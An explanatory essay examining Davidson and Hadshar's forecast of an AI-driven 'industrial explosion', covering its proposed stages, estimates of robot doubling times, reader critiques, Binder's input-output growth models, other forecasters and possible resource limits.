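# Davidson and Hadshar's "The Industrial Explosion" and the case for studying it

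## What is the industrial explosion, and how would it unfold?

The industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar proposed the name in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) and sketched how the explosion might unfold. They assumed that AI could already do human cognitive work and asked what would happen next to mines, factories and machines.

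Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published "The Industrial Explosion" in May 2025. Davidson did the original thinking, and Hadshar did later thinking and the writing. They call it a "rough research note" shared for feedback, and warn that they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions. The label is accurate because several steps in the argument rest on a single figure or an analogy, and Davidson and Hadshar have since conceded some points to their critics.

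### The intelligence explosion and its feedback loops

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's cognitive abilities, in which AI helps build better AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same.

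Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) splits this process into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems do the research of an AI laboratory. They improve training algorithms, data and other techniques that need no new hardware, which produces better AI that then does better research. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which means automating everything from mining the raw materials to running the finished plant.

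The time lags grow from software to chip technology to chip production. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Fitting a new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to start first and the chip production loop last. If better algorithms alone make AI progress very fast on existing chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

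A loop speeds up over time, with each doubling arriving sooner than the last, only if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of meeting this condition by itself and the chip production loop about 80%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, and calls the numbers very rough. The physical loop has the better odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots even without better technology, so any improvement in robot design makes output more than double, though scarce raw materials could offset this. Doubling software research may not double progress, because the easy improvements run out. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the same contrast in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast conversation.

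The industrial explosion overlaps with the chip production loop but is much wider. Forethought's loops all lead to more capable AI, while the industrial explosion leads to more physical things: robots, factories, power plants and whatever those can make. In principle it could continue even if AI stopped improving, because it depends on the number and quality of machines. The two processes reinforce each other, because a bigger industrial base supplies AI with more energy and chips.

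### Why physical growth would start later and run slower

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, and therefore the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion. Cognitive work, at least in key fields such as AI research, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work. Many records of how people do it already exist in documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Cognitive work also happens entirely on computers, which avoids the practical difficulties of acting in the physical world.

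Davidson and Hadshar give two arguments that physical growth would also be slower. The much weaker one compares current rates of improvement. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years. They think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. They base that range on figures from Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15–20% a year (halving in three to four years) but later estimated that they had recently fallen by 40% a year (halving in about 1.4 years).

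This evidence is weak, and the fast end of the robot range is faster than the figure for chips. A reader also pointed out that the chart behind the chip figure shows the best chips doubling only every four to five years since 2008, and one of the authors agreed. So the comparison works for algorithms but is doubtful for chips.

Time lags give a reason, independent of trend lines, to expect physical production to scale up more slowly than AI. Once a developer has trained a powerful AI system, it can immediately run millions of copies. A company that perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow would need years to produce millions of them. Building a complex factory from scratch also takes longer than training an AI system, which currently takes months.

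### The three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages, which they describe as schematic. They say none of the stages is inevitable, since people may choose to stop expanding industry at some point, but they expect growth to pass through all three if nobody intervenes.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour, which needs no new robots. Some manual workers produce much more than others, and even the best may fall short of what a human body can do. AI could close part of that gap. Workers would wear sensors, perhaps just a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI system would watch them work and give each person specific advice in real time. The same data would help it find better ways to run a whole factory or industry. It could also coordinate many people on a complicated project by tracking what everybody does and adjusting the plan.

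This stage comes first because it requires only cognitive advances. Many workers would be available, since people whose office work had lost its value could still do physical labour. The pace would depend on regulation and people's ability to adapt. Davidson and Hadshar do not recommend any of this, and say that people might lose freedom and other things they value in exchange for the extra output. They are unsure whether wages would rise, since physical work would be in demand but many new workers would be competing for it. The gain in output is limited because humans can only work so efficiently.

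At that ceiling, further demand for physical labour funds the development of robots and other physical actuators, which are machines that act on the physical world, such as robot arms and self-driving excavators. Machines would gradually take over more of the work, while people would keep the tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage. Eventually, robots would do every manual task better than the best human. Davidson and Hadshar think this is technically feasible because human bodies prove that human-level physical skill is possible. They add that evolution is a blind search, so it would be surprising if it had reached the physical limit.

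The second stage is complete when production reaches full automation, meaning that machines can do every task production needs, including making more machines. A large set of factories would replicate collectively, rather than any single robot copying itself. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the output includes everything the set began with. The set has to cover every step, because if people still have to do one by hand, the supply of people for that step limits the growth of the whole.

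Most of the robots need not look human. Humanoid robots make sense early on, because most existing equipment suits human operators, but designers could gain a lot of efficiency by abandoning the human form. The first capable robots might mostly make other robots, since that work would be so valuable.

The third stage begins when automated factories approach a physical limit on how fast they can build things. Designers would then have a reason to keep shrinking their machines, because smaller things are quicker to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large organisms, and the same should be true of machines, since a small object has more surface area relative to its volume and can absorb more material per unit of mass. (Davidson and Hadshar refer to Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* for the detailed case.) The end point is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide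 range of structures. Forethought's podcast uses the name "atomically precise manufacturing" for this stage and "autonomous replicators" for the one before it.

### Would the stages come in this order?

In June 2025 Davidson and Hadshar also posted *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who follow AI closely. The post drew a long comment thread, and several readers attacked the sequence it proposes.

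Some readers asked why there would be a stage of large robots at all. A superintelligent AI might find nanotechnology easier to develop than humanoid robots, and faster to test and improve. One reader suspected that it would need only a single laboratory and a few days, which would make most of the essay irrelevant. Another replied that designing nanotechnology might take far more computing power than exists, if simulations have to replace experiments, and that getting much more computing power would require expanding industry first. The first reader argued that even crude nanotechnology could fill a beaker with copies of itself and try about a billion experiments at once, so a shortage of computing power would matter only if it held the AI back before that stage.

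One author granted some chance that the world skips the robot stage, and said that the three stages were never meant to rule this out. The same author explained that the essay assumes abundant AI labour no stronger than top humans. Much of the argument depends on that assumption. If a software intelligence explosion runs a long way on existing chips and produces minds far beyond any human expert, the objection is strong and ordinary robots may matter little. But Forethought also describes a scenario, which it considers fairly plausible, where a software explosion improves AI about a thousandfold in effective computing power and then slows down. AI would then need more chips and experiments, and so more industry of the familiar kind. Davidson and Hadshar similarly say that a lack of physical infrastructure for experiments may hold back some technologies until the industrial explosion is under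 way.

Another reader doubted that small size gives much of an advantage. They argued that microbes multiply quickly mainly because they feed on ready-made organic compounds, which takes around 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram. A system that starts from rock needs something like 100, whatever the size of its machines. They added that tiny machines in bulk would obstruct one another and struggle to shed heat. An author answered with duckweed, a floating plant that makes its own food by photosynthesis and still doubles within days. The reader replied that duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, where natural processes have already separated them. The reader seems to be right about machines made of metal and silicon, but duckweed is still a good counterexample for machines made mostly of carbon.

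Biological robots are another candidate for the next step after human labour. A commenter imagined organisms the size of fruit flies, with AI-designed DNA, that would multiply quickly and then merge into large working bodies through something like metamorphosis. Starting from 1,000 flies of one milligram each and doubling every two days, the population would reach the mass of 10 billion 100-kilogram robots in about 100 days. The arithmetic is right (it takes about 50 doublings), but the biology is speculative. One of the paper's authors replied that metamorphosis changes a single organism, and that fusing millions of them is a big jump. They added that larger and more sophisticated organisms reproduce more slowly, and asked how such creatures would take instructions or adapt to what the economy needs. Another reader thought that designing the organisms would in itself require a superintelligent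 understanding of biology. Still, the author agreed to broaden the nanotechnology category to include small-scale biotechnology. This is sensible because living things already show that small self-replicating machines can exist, and nobody has built a non-biological one.

AI-directed human labour might hardly register as a separate stage if companies deploy capable robots in large numbers before any intelligence explosion, as one reader suggested they might. Cars and drones already exist in quantity, and the reader thinks they lack good enough AI to control them. If general-purpose robots followed the same path, millions would already be in place when AI suddenly improved. This is a real possibility, but robot makers would first have to find buyers for machines that do not yet work very well. Cars sold in the millions because people could drive them without AI. By Davidson and Hadshar's count,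 manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total when the essay came out.

Another reader saw no point in directing humans even without such a stockpile. They argued that manual skill depends on muscle memory, which live instructions cannot supply, and that workers would have to relearn their jobs every time an AI system changed the process. They thought it would be easier to take over an old factory, repurpose its machinery and train a controller in simulation. The paper is vulnerable to this objection, and one of its authors admitted elsewhere in the thread that it is unclear whether instruction alone can lift ordinary workers to the level of the best. But the objection assumes that existing machines can do most of the work once an intelligent system controls them. Where they cannot, people are the only general-purpose bodies available in large numbers.

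Perhaps the most likely outcome is that the first two stages run side by side. A commenter gave some reasons to expect this: factories depend on unwritten knowledge that an AI system would have to learn on site, governments may slow automation to protect jobs, and firms may refuse to share trade secrets with an outside AI service. A state could avoid many of these obstacles by building a fully automated supply chain from scratch in a special zone, while older firms elsewhere kept using human workers directed by AI. Another commenter suggested naming the stages after what improves in each, as labour optimisation, labour automation and miniaturisation. An author replied that these names described the underlying dynamics better but were perhaps too abstract as labels for the stages.

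## How do Davidson and Hadshar estimate its speed?

While people and robots work side by side, output grows both because each worker does more and because the number of machines grows. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the two effects separately. They expect AI-directed human labour to give a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in output. For robots, they estimate the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots and other physical actuators takes to double. They estimate how short it would be at the start, how fast it would shrink, and how short it would eventually become.

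### The one-time gain from AI-directed labour

Davidson and Hadshar get the tenfold gain by multiplying three rough factors: better workers (about 2), better-run firms (about 3) and more manual workers (about 2). The product is 12, which they round down to about 10.

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. In a study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. If output follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a worker three standard deviations above it, roughly the best in 740, would produce 1.6 times the mean. A similar study gives 1.9 times. For firms, three papers imply that a rise of two standard deviations multiplies productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations for firms rather than three because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its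 equipment. They give no data for the doubling of the manual workforce, but think that former office workers could "easily" supply it.

One critic, whose remarks a reader copied into the LessWrong thread, objected that the whole estimate depends on assuming that productivity is normally distributed. If productivity has a fat tail, so that a few people produce many times the average, raising everyone to their level would bring a much larger gain. Another commentator replied that studies of measured output usually find a normal distribution, with a clear skew only in elite knowledge work. The critic answered that most measures of productivity can't show a fat tail, which seems fair, since a worker on an assembly line, for example, can't work faster than the line moves.

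In an appendix, Davidson and Hadshar themselves use a study that finds a fat-tailed distribution of worker productivity. Workers one standard deviation above the median are 2 times as productive as the median worker, those two above are 7 times as productive, and those three above are 25 times. With those numbers, the workers' factor would be 25 instead of 2. Davidson and Hadshar do not say what kind of work the study covers, and 2 seems safer for manual jobs, where bodies and machines limit how fast people can work.

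The assumption about extra workers is harder to defend. A reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so the workforce would not double even if every office worker switched. Many of them would also prefer unemployment benefits or a basic income to a factory job. High wages could draw in subsistence farmers, but probably not quickly. One of the authors said in the thread that the analysis makes more sense for the United States and may be too conservative for poorer countries, where workers' productivity starts further below the best.

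The same reader noted that metal and chemical plants typically run around the clock already, so better-directed workers could not raise their output much. They thought factories could not make ten times as much of the same goods, but could add far more value by switching from cars to robots. The estimate also double counts some gains, since a firm may be at the top partly because it has the best workers and machines. Twice as many people sharing the same machines will usually produce less than twice as much. For the United States, a tenfold increase looks like an optimistic estimate rather than a central one.

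### Two routes to a one-year doubling time

For robots, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology plus abundant AI to control it, and estimate the initial doubling time in two ways.

The calculation Davidson and Hadshar trust more treats manufacturing as one factory. Dividing the value of a factory's buildings and machines by the value it adds in a year gives the number of years it needs to produce its own worth. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year takes one year, and one that adds half as much takes two. For US manufacturing in 2022, they put the capital at $5.4 trillion and the yearly value added at $2.6 trillion, which gives about two years.

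The essay labels both amounts "bn", but they should be in trillions of dollars. Manufacturing value added was $2,684.5 billion in 2022, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official statistics, lists manufacturing capital at $5,464 billion. The ratio of capital to value added is therefore 2.04 years, and the 2023 figures give 2.00, so the unit error doesn't affect the result. Value added had reached an annual rate of $3.168 trillion by the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*, but updating the ratio would also require the capital stock at that date.

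Another mistake in the appendix table is that the formula for doubling time is inverted. It divides value added by capital, which gives 0.49, a yearly growth rate. The formula for the robot calculation below is also inverted. In both cases, the worked numbers are divided in the correct order.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Davidson and Hadshar think this matters little because very ambitious projects have taken less. The ratio also leaves out human labour, which is very roughly half of the total cost, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. Finally, they think AI control could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

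The doubling would take two years if the original factory did all the work. It would take about 1.4 years (2.04 times the natural logarithm of 2) if every new machine started work immediately, because growth would compound. Construction delays would offset some of that gain.

A more serious problem is that most of US manufacturing does not make factories. In CEIC's figures for 2022, machinery makers held $328 billion of the sector's capital, or 6%, while chemical producers held 27%. A chemical plant cannot turn its value added into more chemical plants without steelworks, machine builders and construction crews. So the two-year figure assumes that the economy has already shifted towards making capital goods. Input-output models address this problem directly.

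The other calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. Davidson and Hadshar imagine that self-replicating humanoids appear tomorrow, cost the same as today's robots and can do any physical task a person can. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot would work three times as many hours, because it could work day and night, and be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They chose that cost from a range of $30,000 to $150,000, for which the same calculation gives one and a half to seven and a half months.

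Davidson and Hadshar think the five-month estimate is too simple, mainly because it understates the cost of factories. The price of a robot today includes a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the robot population is to double in one year, new factories must pay for themselves in one year, so that part of the price rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling, it rises fivefold. Building factories faster also costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building one within weeks.

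Davidson and Hadshar think these problems fade at around two years, because a robot would by then have produced six times as much as in five months. The correct multiple is 4.8, but two years is still long enough, since the fivefold increase affects only the factory's share of the price. One year leaves much less room, because the robot would earn 2.4 times its present price in that time, so factory costs could make up no more than about 16% of the price. They settle on one to two years, then halve it, assuming that human cognitive labour, which AI would replace, accounts for half the cost of building a robot. That again gives about a year or less.

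The appendix concludes that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", whereas the main text gives about one year. Davidson and Hadshar see reasons to expect the shorter end of the appendix's range in practice, because people would help the robots and firms could convert existing factories before building new ones. They add that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

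A doubling time of a few years is easier to defend than one year, because both calculations assume that all output is reinvested. One of the authors admitted this on LessWrong, noting that people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest only 20%. If that continued, doublings would take five times as long, or five years instead of one.

### Robot numbers and prices in 2026

Robot stocks have grown more slowly than any of these rates. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the world's robot stock most recently took six years to double. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.664 million industrial robots in 2024, up 9% from 2023, according to GMT8 Press' *China has the largest stock of industrial robots in the world* (2025). At that rate, the stock would double in eight years. China's stock, however, doubled in three years to just over 2 million.

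The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base, though counts vary widely. The market researcher IDC put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. The highest figure is from an industry report cited in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

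A rise of 432% in a year means a doubling about every five months. This happens to match the payback calculation but isn't evidence for it, because human workers and existing supply chains produce these robots, and an industry this small can grow quickly by using a little more of both. Early doublings would also barely affect total output, because there are so few robots compared with human workers.

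The price assumption is harder to check. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the roughly 542,000 units installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 each, near the bottom of the range Davidson and Hadshar use. But most of those machines are fixed arms, which cannot do everything a person does, so $100,000 for a fully capable humanoid is still a guess.

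### How quickly would growth accelerate?

With fixed technology, the number of robots grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same workforce builds them twice as fast, and the doubling time halves. How quickly the doubling time shrinks therefore depends on how much production it takes to halve the cost of making a robot.

Economists use experience curves to describe the observed fall in a product's cost as more of it is made. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected figures from other sectors, mostly from a 2013 paper by Nagy and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues.

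| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 |

Davidson and Hadshar judge that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. This range excludes the slow end of several rows in the table, where halving the cost takes ten doublings.

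A reader questioned the 0.2 for chips, because it would mean that each doubling of production cuts costs by 97%. The reader put the fall at 20–30%, or about two doublings to halve the cost. The figures probably differ because Bloom and colleagues count cumulative research spending rather than units made. Their rows therefore apply to robots only if robot research doubles whenever the robot population does. Davidson and Hadshar find that assumption roughly reasonable, since twice as many robots provide twice the opportunity to gather data and run experiments.

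A deeper problem with experience curves is that production in most industries has grown fairly steadily, so it is hard to tell whether costs fell because firms made more or because time passed and science advanced. If time matters a lot and the number of robots doubles every month, robot costs will fall less per doubling than solar panel costs did over decades.

Another reader argued that the curve should instead be steeper, because a superintelligent AI should learn more from each robot than human engineers do. One of the authors replied that learning ten times as much per robot would bring a single jump, after which costs would follow the old slope. For example, the doubling time might reach one month at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. The reader countered that modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand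 failures. The author accepted that gains on this scale could look like a permanently steeper curve.

A simple example, which is not in the essay, shows how much the acceleration matters. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5, the next three 0.75, and so on. Infinitely many of these periods would add up to only 6 years. The number of robots would then be infinite, so some limit must slow growth before that point. If the doubling time starts at five years, the total is 30 years, which is why the reinvestment rate matters so much.

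### How fast could it eventually become?

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the maximum speed on the fastest-breeding animals that have brains. They exclude bacteria, some of which double within hours, because bacteria are probably too simple to rebuild an economy. That would take either elaborate instincts or the ability to follow instructions from AI.

Fruit flies take seven days to grow from egg to adult at 29°C, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. On a naive count, one pair becomes 202 adults in eight days, which means the population doubles about once a day. But flies are weak, and nobody can program their brains like a chip. Rats are a more conservative comparison, and in good conditions their numbers double in about six weeks.

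The number of robots might reach the Earth's limit before technology gets that good, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many the Earth could support. They expect energy to set the limit. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts to the Earth, and a human body runs on about 100 watts. If humanoids were as energy-efficient as people, 5% of the sunlight could power 10^14 of them. Starting from 100,000 humanoids, that allows a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. The starting number is probably out of date, but a count twice as high would remove only one doubling.

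The outcome depends almost entirely on the experience curve. In the table below, the final doubling times match Davidson and Hadshar's (a few days, a few hours and less than a second), and the total times extend the example above.

| Robot doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Total time for 30 doublings | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 10 years | about 6 days |
| 3 | about 6 years | about 9 hours |
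| 1 | about 2 years | about 0.03 seconds |

No factory could copy itself in 0.03 seconds, so the fastest curve must break down before that point. Davidson and Hadshar therefore use the calculation only to argue that doubling times could fall to days or weeks, and they take those figures from biology.

Davidson and Hadshar called a doubling time of days or weeks an upper bound on the speed. A reader objected that evolution did not search for the fastest possible replicator, so biology need not set the limit, just as a cheetah's top speed does not limit a robot's. If biology can double in days, the reader argued, a superintelligent designer could probably do better. One of the authors agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but said the estimate could err in either direction, since a fruit fly may lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy. This is fair, because flies and rats show that complex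 things can copy themselves quickly, but not that things able to build steelworks can.

Davidson and Hadshar also warn that the calculation covers only robots. Factories, machines and infrastructure may have less favourable experience curves, and any type of capital that improves slowly and has no substitute would slow the growth of the rest. Suppose buildings and power lines make up a fifth of the cost of the whole system and never get cheaper. Even if everything else became free, the doubling time could fall only to a fifth of its starting value, from one year to about ten weeks.

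## Do later growth models and other forecasters agree?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives a much more detailed estimate of this speed in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder calculates from official US statistics that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, which is close to the essay's initial doubling time of a year or less. But Binder also finds that an economy starting from today's mix of industries would need several years for its first doubling.

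The two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting that they compare the value of factories with what the factories produce. Binder thanks Davidson for comments and builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt. The agreement between the estimates is good evidence that the arithmetic holds with better data, but not that full automation will happen, since both estimates assume it.

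### How to calculate a maximum growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used it in 1945 to predict US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes.

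Suppose, for example, that an economy makes only steel and machines, and has 100 machines. In a year, one machine can make either 10 tonnes of steel or one new machine, and each new machine requires 10 tonnes of steel. If 50 machines make steel, they produce 500 tonnes, just enough for the other 50 to make 50 new machines. The economy therefore grows by 50% a year, and no other split does better. If 80 machines made steel, only 20 would be left to build machines, and if 20 made steel, there would be only enough steel for 20 new machines.

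If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 10 of the 50 new ones replace them, and the growth rate falls to 0.4. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, which is 1.7 years here, provided new machines start work at once.

Binder solves the same problem for 398 US industries together. The equation is x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment and buildings, and gKx is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow at rate g. The equation leaves no output for consumers. Only one value of g lets all the industries grow at the same rate, and it is the maximum growth rate.

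The essay's calculation counted chemical plants as if they could make factories. In Binder's model, a chemical plant contributes to growth only to the extent that the other growing industries need its chemicals.

### A fully automated economy with today's methods

In the first part of the series, Binder assumes that robots and AI replace every worker but that each industry otherwise works as it did in 2017, the year of the latest detailed tables. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it hardly ever stops. One data-centre server replaces more than a hundred workers, if a common estimate of the human brain's computing power is right.

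The growth rate depends on how many hours the factories run. At current hours, the economy grows at a rate of 0.56 a year and doubles in about 15 months. At what Binder calls emergency utilisation, where plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance, the rate is 0.79 and the doubling time is under 11 months. The table starts with free labour at emergency utilisation and adds one complication at a time.

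| Added to the model | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Doubled capital costs for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of 6 months for buildings and 1 month for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption, under a standard economic model of saving | 0.32 | 26 months |

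Robots and computing have little effect on how fast the economy can grow because they are a small part of what it has to build. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing and data centres together make up about 2% of output. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times the computing power, the economy would double in about 18 months.

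The United States does not seem to be a special case. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at current operating hours for 18 developed countries, using coarser tables. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, the same as the US rate in this version of the calculation.

The model covers 398 industries, but data on how much capital they need exist only for about 70 broader groups, so many different industries share the same figure. The tables also measure goods in dollars rather than tonnes, and prices would change a lot in an economy like this. "About a year" is a fair reading of the result, but the model is too imprecise for the second decimal place to mean much.

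### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machines and metals, to grow at that rate. Binder's second post models how fast that mix could change. It assumes that robots and AI are available from the first day and that people's consumption stays at its present level. In the model, a planner chooses which industries to expand at each moment, but no industry can produce more than its existing equipment allows.

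Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants run day and night and new ones start work immediately, it first doubles after 2.4 years.

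On Binder's most plausible assumptions, construction delays and extra consumption lengthen this to roughly four to five years. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a 30% saving rate and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% speeds growth very little, because there is a limit to how fast the industries that make machines and buildings can expand.

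Davidson and Hadshar hoped that firms could speed up the early doublings by converting existing factories. Binder tested a version of this by letting the planner take apart existing buildings and equipment and reuse the pieces. This saved a few months at most, because much of the country's capital is housing, which is no use for building factories, and most of the rest makes things people still need. The essay's appendix gives "a few years" for the initial doublings, which fits Binder's results better than the one-year figure in the main text.

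In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of GDP into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1% of GDP, it doubles in about twelve. Making the starting investment more than a hundred times smaller delays the doubling by only about seven years because the robot economy grows exponentially.

### Faster methods without new inventions

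Existing production methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and interest rates are low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that if firms instead chose methods that suit robots, the growth rate would be between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Part of the gain comes from leaving out things that exist only for human workers, such as offices and payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this change, which brings the rate to 0.88. Another part comes from building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so for nearly all of that life the machine's output is tiny relative to the economy. Better management and a shift towards labour-intensive methods also help. Together, the four changes bring the rate to 1.28,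 or a doubling in six and a half months.

Older methods can be faster still. A steel mill of 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. Binder lets the model select among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that are comparable across the years. With the most generous set of assumptions, the rate reaches about 1.7 to 1.8. Some of these comparisons are weak because they rely on inflation-adjusted prices to compare products that differ, such as a machine from 1987 and one from 2017.

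Construction delays limit how much more such changes can speed up growth. If it takes six months to bring a factory into use, an economy that doubles every four months has more than doubled before the factory makes anything. Better equipment then helps less and less, and only faster construction can raise the growth rate much.

One reader had made a cruder estimate of how long a machine shop would take to copy itself, and also got about a year with human staff. The reader then cut this to about five weeks, mostly by making everything five times smaller, because many industrial processes run faster at small scale. This supports the essay's idea that machines would shrink, but the reader admitted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The estimate also does not cover how much of the tiny economy's effort would go into making things of useful size.

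### Other forecasters

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect output to double at first every few years, or even every few months. In one of their examples, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and spend three quarters of their capacity doing so, which gives a doubling about every two and a half years. Their other arguments are that a robot could pay for itself in under six months and that fruit flies multiply within days. Davidson and Hadshar use nearly the same arguments and thank Moorhouse for feedback, so this estimate adds little independent support.

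*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is faster than "The Industrial Explosion". A LessWrong reader thought the two were broadly similar, with the essay perhaps two to four times slower, and one of the essay's authors agreed that they were not far apart. One *AI 2027* author has called that scenario an extremely unconfident guess, and gives a chance of between 5% and 50% to an even faster one, in which superintelligent AI uses laboratories around the world to develop nanotechnology within three months.

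Kokotajlo and colleagues later moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The new date changes when an industrial explosion might begin, but not how fast it would go.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, based its estimate on the suppliers of robot parts instead. By Binder's account, its 2025 study found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, and that established types of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months. Binder's own model passes 20 million robots about four years after full automation. A few years of production at Epoch's rates would reach the same total. Epoch's estimate is a more useful check than the others because it uses different data.

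### Could materials, energy or chips hold growth back?

A critic of the essay argued that cheap robots would make land, energy and raw materials scarce and expensive. Mines are especially slow to open. Finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining usually takes over a decade, planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6 years. One of the authors replied that a three-year construction time need not limit growth to one doubling every three years, since a robot economy that doubles yearly could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. The reply is right about construction but doesn't address the decade of exploration.

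The essay argues that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth. Another reader thought this record too short to prove much. The economy has grown 10,000- to 100,000-fold over the past 10,000 years, so it would be surprising if shortages capped growth during the next tenfold increase, but not very surprising if they did so during the next thousandfold increase.

Metals would probably not be a serious problem at first, judging by Binder's figures. Iron and aluminium are abundant, and poorer ores of the other metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Copper is the bulk metal in shortest supply. The ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, and building an economy ten times larger would lower that to about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least 100 times as much energy.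 Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses, though the parts would be larger.

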